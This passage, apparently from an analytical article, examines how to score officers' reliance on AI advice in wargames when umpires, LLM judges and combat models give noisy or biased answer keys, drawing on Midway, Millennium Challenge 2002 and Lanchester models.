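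With three or more raters, a trainer can estimate each rater's error rate separately. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) sets out the standard method for cases where the true answers are unknown. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which anesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One anesthetist rated the same forms three times, several weeks apart, much as the umpire would.

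Walter and Irwig explained why at least three raters are needed. With two raters and a yes-or-no question, there are five unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the true share of yes answers, but the ratings supply only three independent counts. Three raters give seven unknowns and seven independent counts, which is just enough.

In Walter and Irwig's example, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases. But only about 5% of the men had the condition, so the standard errors on those estimates were 11, 17 and 12 percentage points. Bad recommendations from a good AI aid would be similarly rare, and a trainer would have far fewer than 1,692 rulings to work with.

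Liu and colleagues combined this kind of estimate with their corrected score, so that forecasters' answers serve as one another's key. They tested it on 14 sets of real forecasts about geopolitics and other subjects, where they also had the true answers. On nine of the 14, the correlation between forecasters' corrected scores and their true Brier scores was above 0.8. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using the method to score predictions about whether scientific findings would hold up when someone repeated the research. The correlations are encouraging, but the average number of answers per question ranged from 18 to 1,301 across the 14 sets, and a wargame may have only one umpire.

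### Why agreement proves so little

All these estimates assume that raters make their mistakes independently. When raters share mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy would predict, and the formula for d gives only a lower bound on e. Suppose an umpire who overrates armor gets the same 15% of rulings wrong every time and errs at random on 5% of the rest. Two rounds of rulings will differ in 0.85 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 8% of cases, so the formula gives an error rate of 4%, but the true rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 19%. If the umpire made only consistent errors, the two rounds would never differ, however many rulings were wrong.

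Hard cases have a similar effect even when the umpire has no fixed bias. If the umpire never errs on the easy half of the rulings and errs at random on 40% of the hard half, the two rounds differ in 24% of cases. The formula then gives an error rate of 14%, but the true rate is 20%.

Adding umpires helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Walter and Irwig expected clinicians' errors to be positively correlated, because people with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients in similar ways. Such correlation is hard to detect. In their X-ray example, the second of three readers seems the least accurate, but they noted that the figures would also fit shared errors by the other two. Similarly, if two umpires from the same staff college make the same errors, a more independent colleague could look inaccurate.

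Language models acting as judges have the same difficulty. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they share training data and model families, so their errors need not be independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and established methods of combining their votes could not close the gap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which a method that treats three judges as independent picks the wrong answer, even though it has the correct accuracy for each judge. Two of the three share training data and prompts.

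*JABER* (2026), a method for checking data labels, allows that judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. A trainer should consider both possibilities when a panel gives a unanimous verdict on a river crossing.

### Scoring against a probability

A trainer can also score forecasts against the odds of an event instead of a single result. A computer-adjudicated game can estimate those odds by running the crossing 100 times, and a matrix game sets them before anyone rolls the dice. If the odds of a counterattack are 70% and the major said 90%, the trainer can score the major as (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 whether or not the attack comes. This removes the luck of the single roll, so the trainer needs fewer decisions to assess the major.

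*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) calls such methods proxy scoring rules and explains that they depend on an unbiased proxy, which here is the 70%. The umpires' odds can be too high on one move and too low on the next without favoring the wrong forecaster, as long as their errors cancel out and are unrelated to the trainee's. But if the umpires consistently say 70% when the real chance is 90%, a trainee scores best by forecasting 70%. One suggested proxy is the average of many people's forecasts, moved somewhat further from 50%. When Liu and colleagues tested it on their 14 datasets, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true scores on at most six datasets, compared with nine for the corrected score.

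The same idea applies to the decision to accept or override advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, objected that the usual definition of appropriate reliance treats a wrong choice in a near toss-up like an obvious blunder. They proposed measuring how much a person loses, on average, compared with someone who makes the best use of the same information. In the river-crossing example, a force loses 15 vehicles on average in the north and 20 in the south. A major who is advised to cross in the north but crosses in the south therefore loses five vehicles by this measure, even in a game where the northern crossing would have gone badly.

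Guo and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose 85 of 100 recommendations are good and an officer accepts 85 at random. The officer follows the aid as often as a perfect judge would, but is right only 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the time, and all of the loss is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that people followed the AI too often, but that this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so an instructor who told these people to trust the AI less would be addressing the smaller problem.

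This analysis requires the officer's choice before seeing the advice, which a trainer can easily record, and the true answers. With right-or-wrong marks and purely random key error, every average in the calculation shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, so the split between the two losses stays the same but is harder to estimate. An error that favors one side, like the lenient umpire's, can change the split.

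### Setting limits on an unknown error rate

The main obstacle is that nobody knows e for a wargame. Natarajan and colleagues knew it in their experiments because they flipped the labels themselves, and Liu and colleagues could check their estimates against what happened. A trainer has no record of how the brigade would have fared in a real crossing.

The trainer can still narrow e to a useful range. Suppose two umpires who rule separately differ on 18% of moves. Then e is probably at least 0.1, because mistakes they share don't show up as disagreements. Suppose also that the best trainee in the class scores 85% over a great many decisions. A trainee with perfect judgment would score 1 − e on average against a key with random errors, so e cannot be much above 0.15. A classmate who scored 68% then has a true accuracy between about (0.68 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 73% and (0.68 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 76%.

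The upper limit fails if the best trainee makes the same mistakes as the umpire, perhaps because one taught the other or both rely on the same AI aid. The 85% would then partly measure agreement with the umpire, and e could be much higher. If e were 0.3, and the classmate's own mistakes were independent of the umpire's, the classmate who scored 68% would have been right 95% of the time.

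## Outcomes decided by people: seminar and matrix games

How often an umpire errs depends partly on how much freedom the umpire has. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and tables determine every result, as in chess. Under free adjudication, the umpire decides by professional judgment, which the *War Gamers' Handbook* of the U.S. Naval War College compares to judging an art show. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give an initial result, which the umpire can change.

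The two extremes, fixed rules and umpire judgment, both come from Prussia. In the 1820s, officers playing Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's wargame, used tables and dice to work out what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow for real operations, as Epstein (2026) recounts in *Thumb on the scale*. Wargamers have used both methods ever since.

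Rigid rules judge every trainee by the same tables, so an error in a table, such as overrating artillery, affects everyone. A free umpire can consider things the tables leave out, but may rule differently on the same situation from one day to the next. With semi-rigid rules, a trainer can record both the table's result and the umpire's, then count how often the umpire overrode the table and which side benefited.

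The tables themselves may contain earlier umpires' opinions. At the Naval War College, student officers in a program called Halsey Alfa repeatedly fight a naval war in the Pacific under semi-rigid rules. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) lists a book of combat assessments from previous student games among the sources of the program's tables, along with operations analysis, weapons tests and intelligence.

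### A ruling in a seminar game

Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, describes how a seminar game runs. A referee staff presents the situation and the players propose a course of action. Experts on the staff accept the proposal or answer it with a counter-move, and the staff then tells the players what happened. The game has few formal rules, and they cover matters such as how long each side has to respond.

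Suppose the major's team accepts the AI aid's advice and announces that the brigade will cross in the north at 4 a.m. behind a smoke screen. Three experts discuss the plan. The artillery officer thinks enemy guns will find the bridge at first light and destroy 30 vehicles. The intelligence officer thinks the enemy is watching the south and expects the brigade to lose five. The engineer expects about 12. They have other moves to rule on, so they settle on 12, and the lead umpire tells the players that the brigade is across with light losses.

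The announcement leaves out a disagreement that could change the major's mark. If all three experts expect 20 vehicle losses from a southern crossing, the advice was good by the intelligence officer's estimate and bad by the artillery officer's. A trainer who records only "light losses" can't tell how close the experts came to the opposite verdict.

Large games leave little time to write such things down. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the Naval War College's wargaming department, told the forum that a game with two moves a day leaves about two hours to adjudicate each move. Sorting the orders can take a third of that. Players in one game, Global 14B, submitted an average of 683 orders per move. On that schedule, ten teams of umpires working in parallel would have about 70 seconds for each order.

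Turnitsa notes that the staff of a seminar game can move the timeline back and explore an alternative. This is an advantage for scoring because the trainer can ask the experts about the southern crossing too. Ideally, the trainer would ask before the major chooses and without telling the experts which site the AI aid recommended. Otherwise, the experts may make the southern losses fit the ruling they have just announced.

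### A ruling in a matrix game

In a matrix game, the major has to say what will happen, what measurable effect it will have and why. For example, the major might say, "The brigade crosses in the north by 6 a.m. and loses fewer than 15 vehicles, because it is dark and the enemy is watching the south." Other players can then give reasons this might fail. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) describes several ways to settle the argument.

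The simplest method uses two six-sided dice. The action succeeds on a total of seven or more, a 58% chance. Each strong argument in favor adds one to the roll, and each strong argument against subtracts one. If the major has two good arguments and an opponent has one, the chance of success rises to 72%. If the facilitator decides that the major's two arguments, darkness and an enemy looking elsewhere, are really the same, it falls back to 58%. The outcome therefore depends on the facilitator's judgment as well as the dice.

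Mouat recommends estimative probability for professional games about policy. After the arguments, each participant chooses a card showing the odds of success without discussing the choice, and everyone reveals their cards at once. Suppose seven people choose 30%, 50%, 50%, 70%, 70%, 90% and 90%. The median, or middle value, is 70%, so the crossing succeeds if a roll of percentage dice comes up 70 or lower. The major rolls 82 and the crossing fails.

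In the 2020 edition, Mouat prefers the median or the most common card because they are quick to find. Epstein reports that a later edition recommends the median for groups of fewer than about 20, because it limits the effect of extreme estimates, and advises recording the spread. In this example the estimates range from 30% to 90%, which is especially useful to know if the person who said 30% is the only one with experience of building a bridge under fire.

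The independent cards are meant to use the wisdom of crowds. Mouat cites research in which groups forecast better than individuals if their members have diverse information and don't copy each other. A class of officers who took the same courses may not be diverse enough. Mouat also warns that participants may vote for their own side. If the major wrote one of the 90% cards, changing it to 50% would have lowered the median from 70% to 50%. Trainees should not vote on the odds that will later be used to score them.

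The two games can leave four kinds of record:

| Record | Where it comes from | What a trainer can score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Both games | Whether the chosen plan worked | Says nothing about the other plan |
| Probability | The matrix game's cards | The trainee's forecast, or the choice between two plans if the group rates both | The group may share a mistake |
| Spread | The matrix game's cards, or experts' separate estimates | Nothing directly, but it can flag disputed rulings | Leaving out disputed rulings also leaves out hard decisions |
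| Reason | Both games, if someone writes it down | Whether the trainee foresaw what mattered | Someone has to grade the answer |

The probability is the most useful of these for scoring reliance. If the group gives the northern crossing a 70% chance and the southern one 50%, then by the group's estimate the major was right to accept the advice, even though the crossing failed on the dice roll. But a matrix game doesn't always produce a probability. Under Mouat's rules, an action that nobody challenges succeeds automatically, and a class that trusts the AI aid may not think to challenge an action the aid recommended.

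### The umpire as a player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that umpires are the dominant players in a wargame. He says wargamers are wrong to treat them as impartial controllers, and that doing so is a main reason why adjudication breaks down on new problems. In the river-crossing game, no other player has power comparable to the umpire's. The enemy commander can order a counterattack, but the umpire decides whether it reaches the bridge, how many vehicles it destroys and what the major hears about it.

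Epstein reports that Downes-Martin's remedy is to analyze the umpires' behavior the same way as the players'. A trainer could, for example, check whether one umpire's verdicts favor the AI aid more often than another's on similar moves.

Downes-Martin's criticism is limited to games that explore problems for which there is little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. It does not extend to games that educate officers about well-understood situations. A trainer who sticks to bridging, fuel and road movement therefore avoids much of the problem, but trains officers only on the decisions where advice is easiest to check.

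Practitioners reply that on new problems there is often nothing better than expert judgment. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at CNA (a research organization that works for the US Navy), made this case at the Naval War College forum. As Burns and colleagues summarize his argument, wargames exist to give players a shared story of what might happen. He argues that the largest source of error in that story is people's inability to predict their own future decisions, so a more detailed combat model does little to make the story more accurate. In his view, experts who debate the result will compromise on something plausible, which is accurate enough for most appropriate uses.

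Pellegrino doubted that even experts could say how to repel 20 bombers at sea. The participants agreed that adjudication should aim for a plausible outcome rather than a predictive one, so that the players can continue planning and making decisions.

That is a good reason to run the games, but it makes scoring by outcome harder to defend. In the seminar example, losses of five and 30 vehicles were both plausible to a competent officer. If the umpire may choose either one to move the story along, the major's mark depends on that choice. Pellegrino advised watching the players' decisions instead of the adjudicated results, which an instructor can do by grading the major's reasons.

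### The Japanese games before Midway

The best-known case of an overruled umpire comes from May 1942, when Japanese naval commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse their attack on Midway. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, and the results were remarkably close to those of the real battle. The umpire called his actions impossible and reversed the Japanese losses.

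The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by its curator Rob Doane, gives a more complicated account. The American player sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which left *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* stayed sunk at first but reappeared in a later game about the next operation.

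In the real battle, American carrier-based dive bombers sank both carriers and a third, *Soryu*. B-17 bombers from Midway attacked much as they had in the game, but none of their bombs hit a ship. Doane considers Ugaki's decision sound because high-level bombers could seldom hit a ship moving at speed.

The dice may even have made the correct number of hits impossible to roll. If the number of hits was the total of the two dice, the average attack would score seven hits and the worst would score two. Ugaki's three, though still too high, would then have been close to the lowest possible result.

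It is hard to say which ruling belongs in an answer key. The umpire's original ruling of nine hits and two lost carriers was a bad estimate of what bombers from Midway could do, so an officer deciding whether to fear them would have learned more from Ugaki's three hits. But the original ruling was a fairly good estimate of how the battle would end, and it would have been the better warning for an officer who assumed that American aircraft could not surprise the fleet.

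We also can't be sure that any of this happened. No records of the game survive, and the story comes from one participant, the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, who co-wrote a book about the battle in 1951. Historians have found several errors in Fuchida's accounts. For instance, he wrote that the Japanese strike aircraft were minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but according to official records, the Japanese planes were still in their hangars.

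Fuchida wrote that Ugaki frequently set aside umpires' rulings and that every operation in the game went smoothly as a result. If this is true of the game as a whole, Ugaki is harder to excuse. One correction may be justified, but a long series of corrections that all help the same side looks like bias. Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025) lists "Senior Officer Present" among adjudication methods.

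### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 has a similar reputation and is better documented. The three-week exercise involved 13,500 people at 26 sites and cost $250 million. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded the opposing force, considered it rigged to validate the concepts it was supposed to test, according to an Army Times article reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) called it a poster child for how not to run a wargame. Anderson had been on the opposing team.

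Van Riper's memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, describes a disputed ruling. After the opposing force's missile attack on the American fleet, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage and listed major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The exercise's control group ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship.

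According to the memo, the control group had based its figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [the American side] to continue the exercise". It was therefore working out how many ships the exercise could spare, which was a different question from the naval expert's. That was reasonable when thousands of people were waiting to train, but the figure is useless as an estimate of what the missiles would have done.

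The naval expert's first estimate also contained an error. A later check showed that a fault in the linked simulations had prevented American missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the number of ships lost fell by only one, the cruiser *Antietam*. This suggests that the fault does not explain the gap between the expert and the control group.

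The memo describes other restrictions, including one set of night rules under which only the Americans could start combat. From July 29, the exercise director bypassed the opposing commander, Van Riper, and gave instructions directly to his staff, so the battlefield no longer depended on Van Riper's decisions. The director did this because the Americans had not yet created the conditions for a landing and the simulation had to match events involving real troops.

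Van Riper was a party to the dispute, so the memo isn't a neutral history. But it is more measured than the word "rigged", and rates the effect of each restriction separately, from minimal to significant. The military said publicly that the game had properly validated its major concepts. The Wikipedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002* attributes that statement to a spokesman for Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise. But in its own review, the command acknowledged that it had constrained free play to give the American side a win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

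Suppose an officer on the American side had overridden an AI aid's advice to keep the fleet within range of the missiles. The officer would have deserved credit for saving several major ships by the naval expert's count, but would have looked overcautious by the control group's. An instructor who has to return sunk ships to play can avoid this problem by recording both the umpire's best estimate of the losses and the losses with which the exercise continued, then scoring the officer only on the estimate.

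### Feedback a trainee has reason to reject

A trainee who disagrees with a ruling may be right. Suppose the major was 90% sure that accepting the advice was correct, the answer key marks the decision wrong, and the major knows that the key is wrong at random in 15% of cases. The key would mark a correct acceptance wrong in 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases and an incorrect acceptance wrong in 0.1 × 0.85 = 8.5%. The chance that the major was right is 13.5 / (13.5 + 8.5) = 61%. If the key were wrong in only 5% of cases, the chance would fall to 32%, and the major should reconsider the decision.

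But the calculation starts from the major's own confidence. An officer who is often wrong but always 90% sure would make the same calculation and dismiss the same feedback, so a poor key is least useful to the overconfident officers who most need correcting.

Umpires meet this resistance regularly. Pellegrino told the forum that players usually pick apart the report on their move and conclude that the umpires don't know what they are doing. He called the resulting quarrels between subject matter experts (SMEs) "SME-on-SME violence". Some players stop taking the game seriously. Mouat warns that a game may lose much of its value if players attribute its outcome to the umpire instead of their own decisions, and Mouat's later slides caution against concluding that a game is bad because one lost it.

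When the umpire gives a reason for a ruling, the major can check it. If the umpire says only that the crossing failed, the major can only decide whether to trust the umpire. But if the umpire says the enemy had already aimed guns at the northern road, the major can look for those guns in the intelligence reports from before the decision. If they are there, the major has learned something, even if the umpire exaggerated the damage. Otherwise, the major has good grounds for an appeal, and perhaps for correcting the key.

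An officer who accepts every verdict may be more worrying than one who objects. Over several exercises, that officer will learn what the umpire rewards and score higher for it, and no one will be able to tell from the score whether the officer's judgment of AI advice has improved.

### How often an umpire changes a ruling

Epstein, who founded a company that runs exercises, had language models act as umpires and rule twice on each of 378 player actions from nine games. The games were about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Each player stated an action, its odds of success and the arguments for and against it. The umpire turned these into a target number for a 20-sided die.

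Epstein kept the actions and the die rolls fixed and changed only how the umpire set the target:

- Under the rigid method, a formula converted the player's stated odds into a target and adjusted the roll for the number of arguments on each side.
- Under the semi-rigid method, a model started from the formula's result and could adjust it within limits, giving a reason.
- Under the free method, a model set the target from its own view of the action.
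- In the panel, four models ruled separately as free umpires, and the median of their odds decided.

In one case a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The formula set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

When ruling a second time under semi-rigid rules, Opus 5 changed 2.9% of outcomes and Gemini changed 6.1%. Under free judgment, they changed 15.9% and 13.5%. Epstein expected a model to vary less when it started from a fixed number, so the interesting result is the size of the difference. Copying the formula doesn't fully explain it, because Opus kept the formula's target in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini, yet changed fewer outcomes.

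Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to establish a difference that small. If this holds for other exercises, a trainer would gain more by giving an umpire a table to start from than by looking for a better umpire.

The formula for disagreement between two rounds of rulings gives Opus an error rate of 8.7% under free judgment, based on its disagreement rate of 15.9%. If every changed outcome also changed a trainee's mark, it would take about 470 decisions per officer to distinguish one who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, compared with 290 using a perfect answer key. The 8.7% includes only errors from the model's inconsistency, so any mistakes it makes in both rounds would add to that rate.

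Epstein's data suggest that such shared mistakes could exist. The players put their average chance of success at 58.5%, while the formula gave 74% and the AI umpires gave between 67% and 77%. Either the players were too modest or every umpire was too lenient, but the data can't show which.

Similar overall success rates can also hide many disagreements about individual outcomes. The panel changed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so the panel must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. A trainer who compared only the totals would see little difference, but an officer with 20 scored decisions could expect about two results to change.

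Epstein found a similar pattern in the exercise's published conclusions. One conclusion depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every umpire's first run. Another depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed under four of the six AI umpires. That count changed again whenever the same umpire ruled a second time. A trainee's mark for accepting one recommendation may depend on a single ruling, so it is more fragile than either conclusion.

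The spread in the panel's odds did not help identify fragile rulings. Epstein expected the panel to depart from the formula more often when its four models gave widely different odds. The panel departed in 9.1% of cases with a narrow spread and 10.5% of cases with a wide one, and the correlation was almost zero. The models could also express uncertainty in their output, but none did so in 1,511 rulings. This suggests that the spread would not help a trainer discard doubtful rulings, though a panel of people might behave differently.

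Epstein's version of the rigid method would be a poor choice for scoring officers because the player's own claim sets the target, so a player can improve the result by exaggerating the chance of success. With a bonus of 2, a player who claims a 60% chance succeeds 70% of the time, and a player who claims 90% for the same action succeeds 95% of the time. The Naval War College's rigid method avoids this by using tables that do not depend on the player's claim.

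The experiment has other limits, the most important being that there was no correct answer to compare with any ruling. The players also followed a script and could not react to rulings, so the experiment shows how umpires change single results but not how a whole game would have gone. All nine games used the same scenario, and the AI umpires saw less of the game than a human umpire would.

Epstein had no human umpires rule on the same actions either. Midway and Millennium Challenge show that people overrule each other, but two famous cases are too few to estimate how often, and the figures for AI umpires can't be used as a substitute. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. That would be a start, but if they disagreed on 15% of them, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 4% to 26%, given the margin of error.

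A staff college could estimate the error rate better from its own records. If an umpire ruled again on 200 old moves after a few weeks and changed 15% of the results, the rate of changed rulings would be about 10% to 20%, allowing for sampling error. That implies an error rate of roughly 5% to 11%, not counting mistakes the umpire made both times. The work would take one officer a few days.

### NATO's trial of AI umpires

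In November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, a training center in Stavanger, Norway, tested language models as umpires, players' assistants, commanders and scenario writers in a wargame called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the test's three phases. When AI played the whole game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it worked with people, it taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. After the designers rewrote the rules in a more structured format, it followed them much better and its rulings were clearer.

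The center published no error rates, so its results can't be compared with Epstein's in detail. Both sets of results suggest that AI umpires do better when they work from a definite structure. The first phase also points to a danger for training, because a trainee who hears a fluent account of the battle may not notice that the umpire has moved a battalion twice in one turn.

An instructor can catch that mistake by checking the rulebook, but the trial offers no evidence that a better format improves an AI umpire's judgment on questions the rules don't settle.

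## Outcomes decided by a computer: combat models

A combat model calculates the result of each move using its own rules, which it cannot misread the way NATO's AI umpires did. The same inputs always produce the same result. But some of those inputs are values nobody has measured in a war, and a small change in one can reverse the outcome.

### A battle worked by hand

Many combat models use equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Lanchester's square law describes a fight in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit and moves on to a new target when it destroys one. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemy units are firing and how effective each one is.

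Take a battle between Blue, the usual name for one's own side, with 100 units, and Red, the enemy, with 120. Red's effectiveness is 1, which here means that each Red unit destroys a hundredth of a Blue unit per minute. Blue's effectiveness is 1.4. The model works through the battle in small steps:

1. In the first minute, Red destroys 120 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.2 Blue units, and Blue destroys 100 × 0.01 × 1.4 = 1.4 Red units. Blue has 98.8 left and Red has 118.6.
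2. In the second minute, both sides have slightly fewer units firing. Red destroys 1.19 units and Blue destroys 1.38, which leaves 97.6 and 117.2.
3. The model repeats the calculation until one side has nothing left, after about three and a half hours of simulated time.

The final result follows directly from bB² − rR², where B and R are the numbers of units and b and r their effectiveness. This quantity stays the same throughout the battle because both terms shrink at the same rate. With b = 1.4, it starts at 1.4 × 100² − 120² = −400. When Blue has no units left, R² must be 400, so Red wins with 20 left. With b = 1.5, it starts at 600. When Red has no units left, 1.5B² = 600, so Blue wins with 20 left.

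Blue wins whenever b, the single number that summarizes its weapons, training and morale, is above 1.44. If an AI aid advises Blue's commander to attack now, and the trainer judges the advice by who wins, the advice is bad when b is 1.4 and good when b is 1.5. These values are 7% apart, and few analysts could defend their estimate of b to within 7%. An analyst who thinks b is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6 should give Blue a 53% chance of winning, so a trainer who simply picks 1.5 and marks the advice as good has a 47% chance of being wrong.

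Two other assumptions can reverse the result just as easily. Lanchester's linear law describes fights in which extra numbers add no firepower, such as a series of one-on-one duels. Under this law, at 1.4, Blue destroys 1.4 Red units for each unit it loses and wins with about 14 left. Hanley points out in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (2017) that choosing between the laws is essentially an assumption about how the forces command and fight.

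Real forces also tend to stop fighting before they lose all their units. If Red withdraws after losing 30% of its units and Blue only after losing 40%, Blue wins under the square law even at 1.4, because it still has 69 units when Red reaches its limit. Most combat models include some rule of this kind. But according to The Dupuy Institute's *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine*, only two known studies since 1954 have examined when units stop fighting.

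Some advice is much less sensitive to these numbers. If Blue can wait for 20 more units while Red gets none, Blue wins with 64 units left at 1.4 and 69 at 1.5, so waiting is better than attacking now at either value. A trainer can vary the uncertain inputs and score only the decisions for which the better plan stays the same.

### Seeds and repeated runs

Many models use random numbers to decide chance events, such as whether a shot hits. The sequence of numbers depends on a starting number called the random seed. Running the model again with the same inputs and seed reproduces the battle exactly, so an instructor can replay a disputed result and look in the code for the rule that produced it. Changing only the seed produces another possible battle from the same plans.

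A trainer can run the model with hundreds of seeds and score a forecast against the distribution of results. In a version of the worked battle where each kill happens by chance, Blue wins roughly 43% of the time at 1.4 and 61% at 1.5. An officer who gave Blue a 60% chance would score (0.6 − 0.43)² = 0.03 at 1.4 and almost zero at 1.5. The forecast's score changes only a little, whereas a right-or-wrong mark for attacking would reverse.

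With 400 runs, the standard error of the estimated odds is about 2.5 percentage points. This covers only the random variation within the model. If the true value of b is 1.5 and the trainer enters 1.4, even a million runs will still give odds of about 43%. It is better to draw a new value of b from the plausible range for each run, so that the odds also reflect the analyst's uncertainty about b.

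Some models cannot produce a distribution. Hanley notes that simulations of whole campaigns often calculate what would happen on average, as the hand calculation did, so every run gives the same result. Modelers do this because the number of possible states grows so quickly. In Hanley's example, a battle of three units against three has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible states, counting only which units engage which and whether they succeed.

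Being able to inspect a model helps only if someone notices that a result looks wrong. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes turning a board game about military supply into software and running 1,000 campaigns. Chretien, a retired US Army officer who designed the game, wanted to test its rules, not to predict a war. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, even through mountains. Chretien found faults by tracing implausible results back to the rules, and learned more from these errors than from the win rates. A trainer who looked only at the win rates could have run the faulty version 1,000 times without noticing the faults.

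### When an extra unit loses the battle

Few modelers claim that their models predict exact results, but many suggest that the models can show which of two options is better. That would be enough to score a choice between two plans. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) explains that such comparisons require a monotonic model, in which giving one side more combat power never makes its result worse.

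Combat models can fail this requirement. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, an earlier RAND report on the same work, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) traced widespread failures in a simple model to its rules for sending reinforcements based on the state of the battle.

Under such a rule, Red can lose the worked battle by starting with one more unit. Suppose Blue's effectiveness is 1.5 and Red has five units in reserve. At the start and every 90 minutes afterward, the software checks Red's strength and sends the reserves if Red has fewer than 120 units in the field. If Red starts with 119, the reserves join at once and Red wins with 19 left. If Red starts with 120, the reserves wait for the next check. By then Red is down to about 37 units, the reserves arrive too late, and Blue wins with 12 left.

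Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, explored the RAND model much more widely. With Blue fixed at 900 troops, Red started winning at about 2,800 and kept winning as its numbers grew. With Blue at 450, the winner switched many times as Red grew from 700 to 1,800. Vinyard then sampled settings across the model's 18 parameters and mapped how the results changed as pairs of parameters varied. Of the 144 maps, 78 were non-monotonic. In a separate test, rounding errors affected the outcome after 3,278 steps, so even a model with no random draws might give a different winner on another system.

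Adding randomness to a combat model can reduce non-monotonic behavior or make it worse. When Vinyard randomized the rates at which each side inflicts losses, the measure of non-monotonic behavior fell by an average of four orders of magnitude. Some other choices made it about 100 times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had warned that both the amount of randomness and where a modeler adds it can matter a great deal.

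The RAND model is far smaller than the models armed forces use, so its high failure rate does not imply that theirs is the same. But Dewar and colleagues showed that larger models can fail in the same way. Before scoring a decision, a trainer could rerun the battle with each force a few percent larger and smaller. If the winner keeps changing back and forth, the trainer should leave the decision out of the answer key.

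### Comparisons with real fighting

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about war. The best-known warning about this is *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), by Paul Davis, a RAND analyst, and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They argued that the US Defense Department was relying more and more on combat models that in many cases rested on "a base of sand", while spending little to find out whether the models' assumptions about combat were true.

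Some of their examples concern training. The software for major exercises divided the map into hexagons and gave each one average terrain, so officers wrongly learned that they could not get through regions that were passable. The models also gave too little weight to surprise and fast maneuver, so officers wrongly learned that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers. An answer key from such a model would penalize an officer for accepting good advice to attack without that advantage.

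Analysts' results also varied widely. When policymakers asked in 1989 how far NATO could safely cut its forces in Europe, estimates of the minimum force needed ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. Those presenting the estimates did not at first discuss the uncertainty or acknowledge that other studies had reached different results.

Davis and Blumenthal were experienced insiders who gave examples but did not test a sample of models, so their paper does not show how often models are misleading. But others had made similar complaints. In a 1975 RAND study quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), John Stockfisch called for moving talent from model building to empirical work. In 1980 the US General Accounting Office (GAO) described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "relatively primitive".

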